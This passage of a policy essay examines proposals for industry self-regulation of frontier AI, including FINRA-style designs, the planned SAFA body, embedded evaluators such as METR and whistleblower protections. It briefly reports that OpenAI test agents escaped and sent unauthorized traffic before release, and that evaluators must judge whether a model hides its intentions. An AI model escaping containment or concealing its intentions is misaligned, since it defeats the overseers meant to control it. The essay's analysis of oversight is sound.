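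Government control over self-regulation has grown with experience. In the 1930s, the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the stock exchanges to lead and the government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". According to a Cato Institute commentary, that arrangement failed to meet regulatory needs. In 1975, Congress subjected more of the private bodies' rules and punishments to SEC approval or review, and gave the SEC more power to change their rules. An AI standards body modeled on FINRA today would therefore be based on a design that outsiders have corrected for decades.

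### Three designs for AI

Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, proposed an AI version in April 2026. Google published its own proposal in June, and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, followed with a personal essay on July 14. By then, the companies had reason to want a predictable regulator. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions, according to Thomas, so other companies could not learn from them what the government would allow next time.

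Google calls its version a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (Google, 2026) proposes that developers certify themselves at first. Each would publish its own safety framework and, before releasing a materially new model, attest to the FARO that it had followed it. Independent auditors would check once a year whether each developer had followed its procedures. Tests against common standards would begin once those standards existed. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026), Google's Kent Walker describes the audits as "voluntary".

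In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis emphasizes testing models. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Fortune (2026) calls the idea politically astute, because the Trump administration had repeatedly ruled out a licensing system and might accept an arm's-length body that starts with voluntary testing. However, Hassabis does not specify who would decide when the tests are good enough to become compulsory. If the developers on the board could delay that decision, the voluntary stage might never end.

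| | Board seats | Funding | Power to block a release | Supervisor | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA (stockbrokers) | 12 public, 10 industry | Industry fees | Can suspend or expel a firm | SEC | FINRA, SEC, federal court |
| Thomas | Independent majority of two or three; developers elect the industry members | Levy on providers of computing power | Yes, for models that fail required tests | A new agency in the Commerce Department | Board, supervisor, federal court |
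| Google | Independent and industry members, in no fixed proportion | Industry | None stated at first | Commerce, Treasury or Energy could do it | No route given |
| Hassabis | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Mostly industry | No at first, later yes | Federal, agency not named | No route given |

Thomas's design is by far the most complete, and his changes between April and July show how much the rules on seats and funding affect a single company's power over the body. In April, he wanted to give every member company a seat and fund the body from fees on AI labs. By July, he preferred elected industry seats, because one company would find it harder to push through rules that hurt its rivals. He also moved the charge from the labs to the companies that sell computing power, who would pass it on to their customers, so no single developer could threaten the body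 by withholding its fee. A levy of 0.1 percent on $100 billion of computing, for instance, would raise $100 million.

His method for choosing independent board members is less reassuring. A candidate would need majorities of both the sitting independent members and the industry members. On a board with seven independent and five industry members, three industry members could therefore block any critic, which would let companies veto the people meant to control them. Thomas wants independent members whom the industry respects, which is sensible up to a point, since a board that knows nothing about AI would be easy to mislead. The supervisor in his plan could also reject candidates but could not appoint anyone.

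Thomas and Google differ most on what happens before a release. Thomas's design would require safety tests even for models that a company uses only internally, such as the test agents that escaped in the summer, which OpenAI had not yet released. Enforcement staff would audit data selection and training as well as the finished model, and the supervisor could suspend a released model or impose large fines. In Google's design, auditors would work from a fixed set of documents, the company could correct problems before the audit report became final, and the report would go only to the FARO. There are security reasons for keeping some findings secret. A company could also get a clean audit by carefully following a weak framework it had written itself, as it could under the White House accord.

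Google's list of precedents for its plan is also odd. It includes the American Medical Association, which most American doctors can practice without joining because state boards license them, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Companies and brokers fund the accounting board through fees, but the SEC appoints its members, and only two of the five may be accountants. An industry can therefore fund its regulator without getting any seats on the board, but none of the three AI designs uses this option.

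All three designs focus on severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Google leaves matters like jobs, privacy and children's safety to other laws. Tech Policy Press objects that by drawing this line, Google is "helping define what counts as an AI problem". Nguyen and colleagues similarly expect the public to distrust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear. A narrow mandate is reasonable in that experts on bioweapons have no special competence on unemployment. But politicians might think they had dealt with AI when they had dealt only with the dangers that frontier developers chose.

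Unusually, the body Hassabis proposes could coordinate a slowdown among frontier labs if the situation became serious enough. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, so this is the part of the three proposals closest to public opinion. But the body would judge when a slowdown was necessary, and Hassabis gives the public no way to ask for one.

### The Treasury's plan stalls

The federal government seemed close to adopting the idea in July. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The article cited unnamed people familiar with the plan, which the administration had not published.

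According to unnamed sources in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026), financial institutions warned Bessent earlier in the year that advanced models could endanger critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve's payment system. These warnings may help explain why a Treasury secretary was designing an AI regulator and why he turned to a model from financial regulation. The SEC has more experience than any other agency in supervising self-regulatory bodies, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge tests for cyber or biological threats.

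The administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organization for developers of the most advanced models. Two people who had seen a draft described it to The Information for *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Work on the order had reportedly stopped by late August, as Hess (2026) also noted in *US still pinning down AI approach*.

Accounts of the reasons differ. Unnamed sources in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) blame opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026) describes milder opposition from Zuckerberg, based on a White House official who spoke to Business Insider. In that account, Trump telephoned Zuckerberg in the week of August 17. Zuckerberg argued that the people appointed to the body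 should share Trump's preference for light regulation, but did not ask him to drop the plan.

If the official's account is right, Zuckerberg was trying to influence the membership of a regulator before it existed, in a private conversation with the president. Lobbyists also try to influence appointments to government agencies, but the Senate would question an agency head in public before confirming the appointment. A self-regulatory body needs a similar procedure for its first board, because that board will shape the rules for choosing the next one.

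The White House had not completely abandoned the idea by early September. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that the industry would have run the body under either model still being discussed, so a public regulator was no longer an option.

### The companies go ahead alone

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three were working on a self-regulatory body based on Hassabis's proposal, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). This confirmation is the firmest public evidence for the plan, and most of the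 rest comes from unnamed sources.

On September 24, those people told reporters that the body would have no government oversight and might start work by the end of the year or early in 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to 李, the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

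SAFA would reportedly have four main tasks:

- support tests by outside evaluators before a model's release;
- write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents;
- turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices;
- set qualifications for independent auditors.

These tasks would fill some of the gaps in the White House accord, especially the lack of a definition of an auditor. But the signatories agreed to hire auditors by December 31, which is probably before SAFA could tell them what qualifications to look for.

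The companies were still debating whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, already does some of this work, but some people in the working group thought it lacked the resources to keep up. They wanted SAFA to run tests in addition to CAISI's. A better-funded private tester could find dangers that CAISI misses, or it could give Congress an excuse not to fund CAISI properly.

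Possible leaders include the investor David Friedberg, former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in President Biden's White House. Another is Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026. The three companies have reportedly approached him about becoming chief executive (金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026)). Beth Barnes, founder of the evaluation group METR, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano are possible scientific advisers. All these names come from unnamed sources, who said that nobody had yet approached some of the candidates and that some might no longer be under consideration.

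Several of these people know a great deal about AI, but independence would be hard to achieve. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls one of the companies SAFA would oversee, and also advises CAISI. SAFA would define the qualifications for evaluators, and METR might seek work as one. Krishnan's former firm backs the super PAC that opposes state AI laws. Conflict-of-interest rules could address these connections, but nobody has reported what SAFA's rules would be.

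SAFA's membership and scope are just as unsettled. Its standards would be voluntary, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, and SAFA itself would decide which models count as frontier. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably stay outside the first round of assessments, though SAFA could include them later if their models became capable enough. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA's enforcement powers were also undefined. By early December, the companies had not announced a launch, a chief executive or a charter.

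The three companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety. SAFA is supposed to have more power to act than the Forum. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another body would solve the problem, and told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions to answer public concern. That doubt seems fair until SAFA can make one of its founders do something expensive.

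### What changes without a supervisor

Suppose voters elect a president in 2028 who has promised stricter testing. Under Thomas's design, the new president could appoint a supervisor who would order the private body to propose a tougher test by a certain date. If the proposal was inadequate, the supervisor could impose its own test. Under SAFA, the president could ask for a tougher test, but the companies could refuse unless Congress passed a law. Without the supervisor, then, the president cannot overrule the companies, and their decisions do not have to follow a change in public preferences unless Congress acts.

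The answer on agenda control also changes, because Thomas would let the public comment on the supervisor's requests for new rules and require the supervisor to give reasons that a court could review. These rights are modest, since commenting on a rule is much easier than getting one adopted, but an outsider with a strong argument would have an official to take it to. SAFA's founders could offer the same rights in its charter, but could also remove them when the rights became inconvenient.

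Public access to information would probably get worse. An agency that approves rules leaves a public record of proposals, objections and reasons, and Congress can call its officials to testify about a private body's mistakes. However, a supervisor does not guarantee openness. Under Google's proposal, audit reports would stay confidential even with federal oversight.

Protection for critics would change less. Whistleblower laws apply to the companies whether or not SAFA has a supervisor, and none of the three earlier designs would give much new protection to an employee who speaks to the press. Thomas makes one promising proposal, to license the "safety officers" who approve tests inside companies. A licensed officer would have a professional reputation to protect and could take it to another employer. A company could dismiss a licensed officer as easily as an unlicensed one, but the licensed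 officer might fear dismissal less.

None of the designs would guarantee new groups a seat, except perhaps Hassabis's, which includes representatives of open-source developers. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve places for public interest organizations and allied governments. A supervisor could insist on such places, as the SEC insisted on more public seats after the Nasdaq scandal. Without one, a consumer group or a union would have to persuade the companies to let it in.

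A supervisor chosen by President Trump might weaken the rules. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", while Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have all supported a slower pace. An independent SAFA might well adopt standards closer to what most Americans want than anything this administration would approve. That would be good, but SAFA would resemble Dahl's ruler who happens to agree with the people this year, because the companies could loosen the standards the next time their strategy changed and voters could not dismiss anyone for it.

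This choice is harder because, as Thomas notes, the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter lets the president remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. Thomas would therefore give the private board's members staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them. The terms resemble the long terms of Federal Reserve governors, and the removal rule would stop a president from dismissing members who refused to favor a friendly company. But elected officials choose Fed governors, while Thomas's board would choose its own members, so the supervisor's power over the board's rules would be the only strong link to voters.

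### SB 813 and the choice of regulator

California's SB 813, which the Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let AI developers choose their regulator, whereas FINRA's members have only one. Under the original bill, the state attorney general would license private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". A developer could ask any of them to certify its model, and certification would help protect the developer in certain lawsuits over injury or damage. Developers could also forgo certification and face those lawsuits without that protection.

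Supporters of this approach hope that private regulators will compete to develop better tests. But the developers would be their customers, which gives the regulators a reason to be lenient. Suppose three licensed regulators require twelve, eight and four weeks of testing, and their certificates give the same legal protection. A developer racing its rivals will prefer four weeks, and the stricter regulators will lose business until they shorten their tests. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. Nguyen and colleagues call that arrangement the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

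The state could counter this by revoking the licenses of lenient regulators. But it would first have to detect the leniency, perhaps by repeating some of the tests, which is part of the work it had hoped to leave to private firms. Thomas discusses a related proposal to punish every member of a private regulator if one member's failure led the regulator to lose its license. Companies would then avoid lax regulators because they could lose their own legal protection through another member's accident. This would work better for a regulator with many members than for one with two or three, where peer pressure is weaker.

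Legislators later changed the bill. According to Thomas, the bill as of April 2026 would have a government commission set the standards and license "independent verification organizations" to apply them. That version was better by Dahl's test, because a public body would write the standards and private organizations would only check compliance. Thomas criticized it for giving companies no direct role in writing the standards and for remaining voluntary. His first complaint is debatable, since a commission can consult companies without giving them a vote. The second is more serious, because a developer that wanted to cut corners could choose not to take part.

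SB 813 was still pending when Thomas wrote, and it does not seem to have become law before the legislature's two-year session ended on August 31. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November, describes SB 53 as the law California is implementing for frontier AI. SB 53 relies on transparency and has no private licensing system.

### Expertise and speed

People who want the industry involved argue that government cannot hire enough experts or revise its rules fast enough. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, far above federal salaries. Much of what a regulator needs to know is also secret, or known to people at the labs but not written down. Companies could lend staff to the private body's technical committees to help write the rules. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* adds that member fees can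 pay for evaluators and equipment without annual funding from Congress.

FINRA's two speeds for rule changes would be particularly useful for AI. The private body could replace an outdated test as quickly as the companies can under the White House accord, but a supervisor could still object afterwards. The European Union also leaves much technical detail to private standards bodies full of industry participants, as Thomas points out, so government regulation can rely on companies' knowledge too.

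Thomas concedes that Congress could give a government agency all of these advantages, but argues that in practice it does not. The record is better than Thomas suggests. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, funds itself with fees on those banks and pays more than the normal federal scale. It does not pay engineers $1 million, but not every official who checks an AI company needs to be able to build a frontier model.

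*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a system similar to bank supervision. Government agencies and national laboratories would set hazard levels for AI models within six months and specify the safeguards for each level, much as the Energy Department classifies nuclear hazards. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies. This would give the regulator much of the inside knowledge that Thomas wants, while public bodies would still define what counts as dangerous.

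Nguyen and colleagues suggest another way to separate expertise from control. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral money from outside the industry would fund the work of defining "safe". Institutions that serve the public interest would run the evaluations. This is a good division of labor because outsiders would have the most trouble noticing a small concession to a developer in the definition of "safe". The difficulty is where the neutral money would come from. Congress could cut its funding in any year, and voters would have no control over philanthropists either.

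Expertise also cannot settle how much risk the public should accept, as Dahl argued about nuclear weapons. Elected officials can at least intervene in FINRA's case if brokers judge themselves too leniently, but an expert body that only its own experts can correct comes close to what Dahl called guardianship.

### Private power and the Constitution

In the United States, the power to keep a product off the market usually belongs to government. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress generally cannot give such power to a private organization without government oversight. Courts have allowed private bodies to help regulate only when they remain subordinate to public officials.

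FINRA has run into this limit. In Alpine Securities v. FINRA, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would effectively have put the firm out of the brokerage business. A blocked release could cost an AI lab billions of dollars, so a court would probably want at least as much government review of that decision.

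According to the Cato Institute commentary, a private regulator with little government supervision exercises public power without answering to the public, while one with a lot of supervision takes on the procedures and delays it was created to avoid. The history of the SEC and FINRA suggests that supervision would increase over time, bringing those procedures and delays with it.

Thomas responds by accepting close supervision of the most important decisions. A government agency would approve every rule, companies could appeal to it and then to a court, and it could enforce the rules itself if the private body failed to. The Cato commentary instead proposes several private bodies that would write and run tests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, each under an agency that already knows the field. The agency would make any decision to punish a company or block a model, or would quickly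 review the decision before it took effect. Because developers might try to get their models assigned to the most lenient body, CAISI would set a minimum standard for all the bodies.

Both replies seem workable, and under both, elected officials can still control coercive power. The Cato version leaves less of that power in private hands, but it would need several competent agencies while Thomas's needs only one, and Congress has not managed to set up any.

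SAFA avoids most of the constitutional problem by being voluntary. If no law requires a company to join or obey, Congress has not given SAFA any public power. For the same reason, SAFA could not stop a member from leaving and releasing its model anyway. The three companies could sign a contract that penalizes any of them for doing so, but an agreement among rivals to hold back products might break antitrust law.

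### Who sets the terms of entry

A common complaint outside the three companies is that the largest developers would write rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times reported that he agreed AI needs rules but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. His company competes with those labs, so both he and they have a commercial interest in the argument.

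Thomas answers that the cost of obeying the rules would hardly matter to a company that can train a frontier model, since training already costs billions. He and Google would both begin with models that took at least 10^26 calculations to train, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market had passed when Thomas wrote in July. Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier, including those from startups and universities. A company would therefore face no fees or tests until it was quite large.

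This is a good answer about fees, as long as the threshold stays where it is. If the developers inside the body controlled the threshold, they could lower it to cover a smaller rival just as that rival became a threat. For this reason, Thomas gives the government supervisor the power to change it. Hassabis would let the standards body set its own benchmarks, and SAFA reportedly would too. Losing the supervisor here matters to competitors as much as to the public.

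The answer is much weaker for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. These developers could not follow some ordinary safety rules. Once other people have copies, the developer cannot watch for misuse or switch the model off, as a company that runs its model on its own computers can. A rule requiring every developer to be able to suspend its model would sound neutral but would ban open-weight frontier models.

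Such a ban might be justified for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because nobody could recall the model once it was released. But the companies planning SAFA sell access to closed models and would profit from the ban. Hassabis would give open-source representatives seats on the board, which might help if they had enough votes. Thomas would exclude open-weight models from the private body's authority and let the government supervisor write their rules. The supervisor could keep a public register of approved models, tested at public expense. Businesses that used one would have to declare that they had not weakened its safeguards.

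Foreign developers would have even less say. Thomas would make them follow the rules without giving them a vote or a seat, partly because their staff could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests. He notes that foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they did not write. The comparison works for the companies, which can decide whether the American market is worth the trouble, but it is less convincing for people abroad who would be affected by American models and have no vote for Congress, the president or anyone else in the chain.

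## Evaluators, employees and outside groups

Voters can object to a decision only if they find out about it. Three institutions on Dahl's list (free expression, alternative information and associational autonomy) exist partly to help them find out. A few companies hold most of the information about frontier AI that the public lacks. Voters therefore depend heavily on the evaluators those companies admit, on the companies' employees, and on outside groups that can use what the evaluators and employees reveal.

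### Inside access for evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay calling for a slower pace, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Nolan (2026) described the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, but no law prevents Anthropic from ending it. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step, and OpenAI has since published principles for outside assessments, which Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) links to.

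An outside tester normally gets a finished or nearly finished model and a short time to try it. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can also watch models during training, follow decisions about them and question employees directly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from the nonprofit METR received company equipment and a place to work.

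This kind of access matters because problems can start long before a model is released. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic from their test agents in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A tester brought in only to examine the finished model would have missed both the traffic and the audit.

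METR's effort was small, however. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12, a month before the pledge, to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time people and held some fifteen interviews. That is roughly 28 weeks of one person's work to examine a company with thousands of employees.

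### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic chose its own evaluators. Besides METR, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors those companies select. "Entirely" slightly overstates this, because government institutes in the United States and Britain also test models, though only with the developers' agreement.

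METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models to analyze data. Anthropic does pay Accenture, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. They are also commercial partners, and in December 2025 they announced a joint group to bring Anthropic's Claude models to large businesses. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic, but a damning report on Claude would hurt a product that Accenture helps its clients adopt.

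On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, a network of evaluation organizations published a stricter standard. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent. No frontier company owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and their pay does not depend on their findings.
2. Each company admits several organizations with different expertise and lets them report disagreements.
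3. Evaluators can speak to the company's board without a filter and publish their findings and evidence. The company can redact only to protect a few critical interests, such as intellectual property and public safety, in a process with a time limit.
4. Companies do not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such conclusions.
5. Access matches that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

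Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Its arrangement with Accenture seems to fail the first because the two companies do other business together.

In October, researchers at two American think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations, organized a letter, "Trust Needs Evidence", that gives more attention to comparing results. It calls for shared standards that would make evaluations comparable across countries, according to *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier 2026). The Forum's conditions could all hold at two labs, but the public still couldn't tell which lab was more dangerous if the evaluators had measured different things.

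Some critics think that evaluators are too close to the industry for this oversight to work. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the people and donors that connect the Forum's twelve member organizations to one another and to AI companies. After people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1, the Forum's detailed standard from December 2025, Bak-Coleman replied that its employment check misses recent jobs at a lab, past consulting and pending job offers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) adds that AEF-1 cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage. Evaluators who hope to be invited back therefore have a reason to be lenient, even if the company doesn't pay them.

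Gyges (2026) answers the question *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some lab staff. Gyges also argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. That is correct, but an evaluator without such authority can still tell the public something the company would not have disclosed.

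### What METR was able to publish

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions. The first results came on November 5. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

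Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice of these redactions, which Anthropic made on the grounds that the information could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

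Anthropic's reason is respectable, since publishing a method for developing AI faster is unlikely to make AI safer. But other experts cannot check METR's conclusions, so readers have to trust METR. That is still a real improvement on having to trust Anthropic.

The improvement is clearest on thresholds, the levels of capability at which a company has said it will take extra precautions. Anthropic wrote its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had stated in the public version of its August report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa,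 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public learned of this difference only because METR had read both versions. But METR could not make Anthropic revise its report or treat the threshold as crossed.

### How random assignment would change incentives

Anthropic has also proposed assigning assessors to companies at random, as Pielemeier and colleagues note in their comparison of company positions. Suppose a lab pays an evaluator $10 million a year and can choose a different one next year. If an honest but harsh report cuts the evaluator's chance of renewal from 90 to 40 percent, the report costs it $5 million in expected income. If a lottery assigned evaluators to labs and a common fund paid a fixed fee, the evaluator's chance of work next year would not depend on what it wrote. It would then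 have more reason to protect its reputation for accuracy, particularly if someone rechecked a sample of its work.

Regulators have tried making auditors more independent of the factories they audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

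The experiment changed several things at once, so its results cannot all be attributed to random assignment. AI evaluation would also be harder to organize this way. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, whereas there are only a few frontier labs and perhaps a dozen organizations able to evaluate them, so an evaluator would soon be assigned to the same lab again. An inspector can repeat a smokestack reading more easily than a judgment about whether a model is hiding its intentions. Random assignment also does not remove the conflict of interest of an evaluator who hopes the lab will hire her.

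No company can set up the lottery alone, because it requires a common fund and someone neutral to run the draw. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse for accreditation and funding that could fill this role. The auditors that companies are hiring under the White House accord will not come from such a pool, and SAFA has so far reportedly planned only to set auditors' qualifications.

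### What employees can say

In July 2026, two months before the evaluator pledge, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They said competition between companies and between countries was hindering safety, and asked the US government to help "buy time" to address the risks and strengthen oversight. Two nonprofits, Guidelight and Encode, supported the effort. Amodei later used the employees' phrase in the title of his essay, so they may have influenced at least one chief executive.

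A company can dismiss one critic more easily than a thousand, so signing together gives employees some protection. A few employees have spoken alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, publicly put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and stayed at the company. This speaks well of Anthropic, but Hubinger was relying on his employer's tolerance. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so it does not stop a private company from firing someone for what they say.

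OpenAI used to be less tolerant. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that people who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention its existence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman apologized and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company released former employees from the promise. Anthropic then acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms, and said it would not enforce them.

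Both companies changed course because of publicity, which depended partly on Kokotajlo's willingness to give up a fortune. He has since signed the Forum's letter, whose third condition is that companies limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements with evaluators.

American whistleblower law mainly protects people who report that an employer is breaking the law. In a June 2024 letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI", thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind explained that most of the risks that worried them came from legal conduct, so there was no violation to report.

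California closed part of this gap when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Employees can report the danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act on it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

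An engineer outside the safety team who finds a problem may have to rely on California's older law instead of SB 53, and the older law applies only to suspected legal violations. SB 53 does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper. It probably does not protect embedded evaluators either, because they work for METR or Accenture, not the developer.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a federal bill in May 2025 to protect people who report AI dangers. In November 2026, Pielemeier and colleagues still listed mandatory, industry-wide whistleblower protection among the measures Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for. Support from two leading developers should make this one of the easier AI bills for Congress to pass.

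### Pressure on outside groups and where their money comes from

Outside groups can raise issues that an evaluator has no reason to look into. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". A company might cite a clean report on biological weapons when customers complained about something else.

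In 2025, OpenAI used its lawsuit with Elon Musk to demand documents from at least seven nonprofits, most of which had criticized its plan to restructure. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena. In it, OpenAI asked for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then campaigning for SB 53, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using the case to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said that insurers had refused to cover the group after OpenAI subpoenaed it.

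OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the lawsuit. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk, who owned a competitor, was funding or coordinating the groups that opposed it, and Kwon described subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. Encode denied taking Musk's money. Kwon's explanation is a reasonable justification for asking who paid for the brief, but a much weaker one for seeking messages to legislators about a safety bill. Even an OpenAI executive, Joshua Achiam, said publicly that the affair did not look good.

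The subpoenas did not silence Encode, which helped with the employees' letter the following year. The law lets a nonprofit ask a judge to narrow a demand, but a group with five employees may spend months of its budget on lawyers to do so. The government can also put pressure on these groups, as the FTC did when it included METR in its investigation.

Kwon's question about funding deserves an answer whatever his motives. A few wealthy donors have paid for much of the growth in AI safety research and advocacy. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another of these donors. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI developers,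 a gap that would be easy to close. Developers also give money directly, as Anthropic did to Public First Action.

None of this proves that donors dictate what the groups say, and several groups that took money from this circle have harshly criticized Anthropic. But donors decide which groups can afford to operate. A trade union with a million members can pay for its own research out of dues, while an AI advocacy group usually needs one or two foundations to support its plans. The law here upholds Dahl's guarantee of free association, but groups have quite unequal means to use it.

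### Four letters compared

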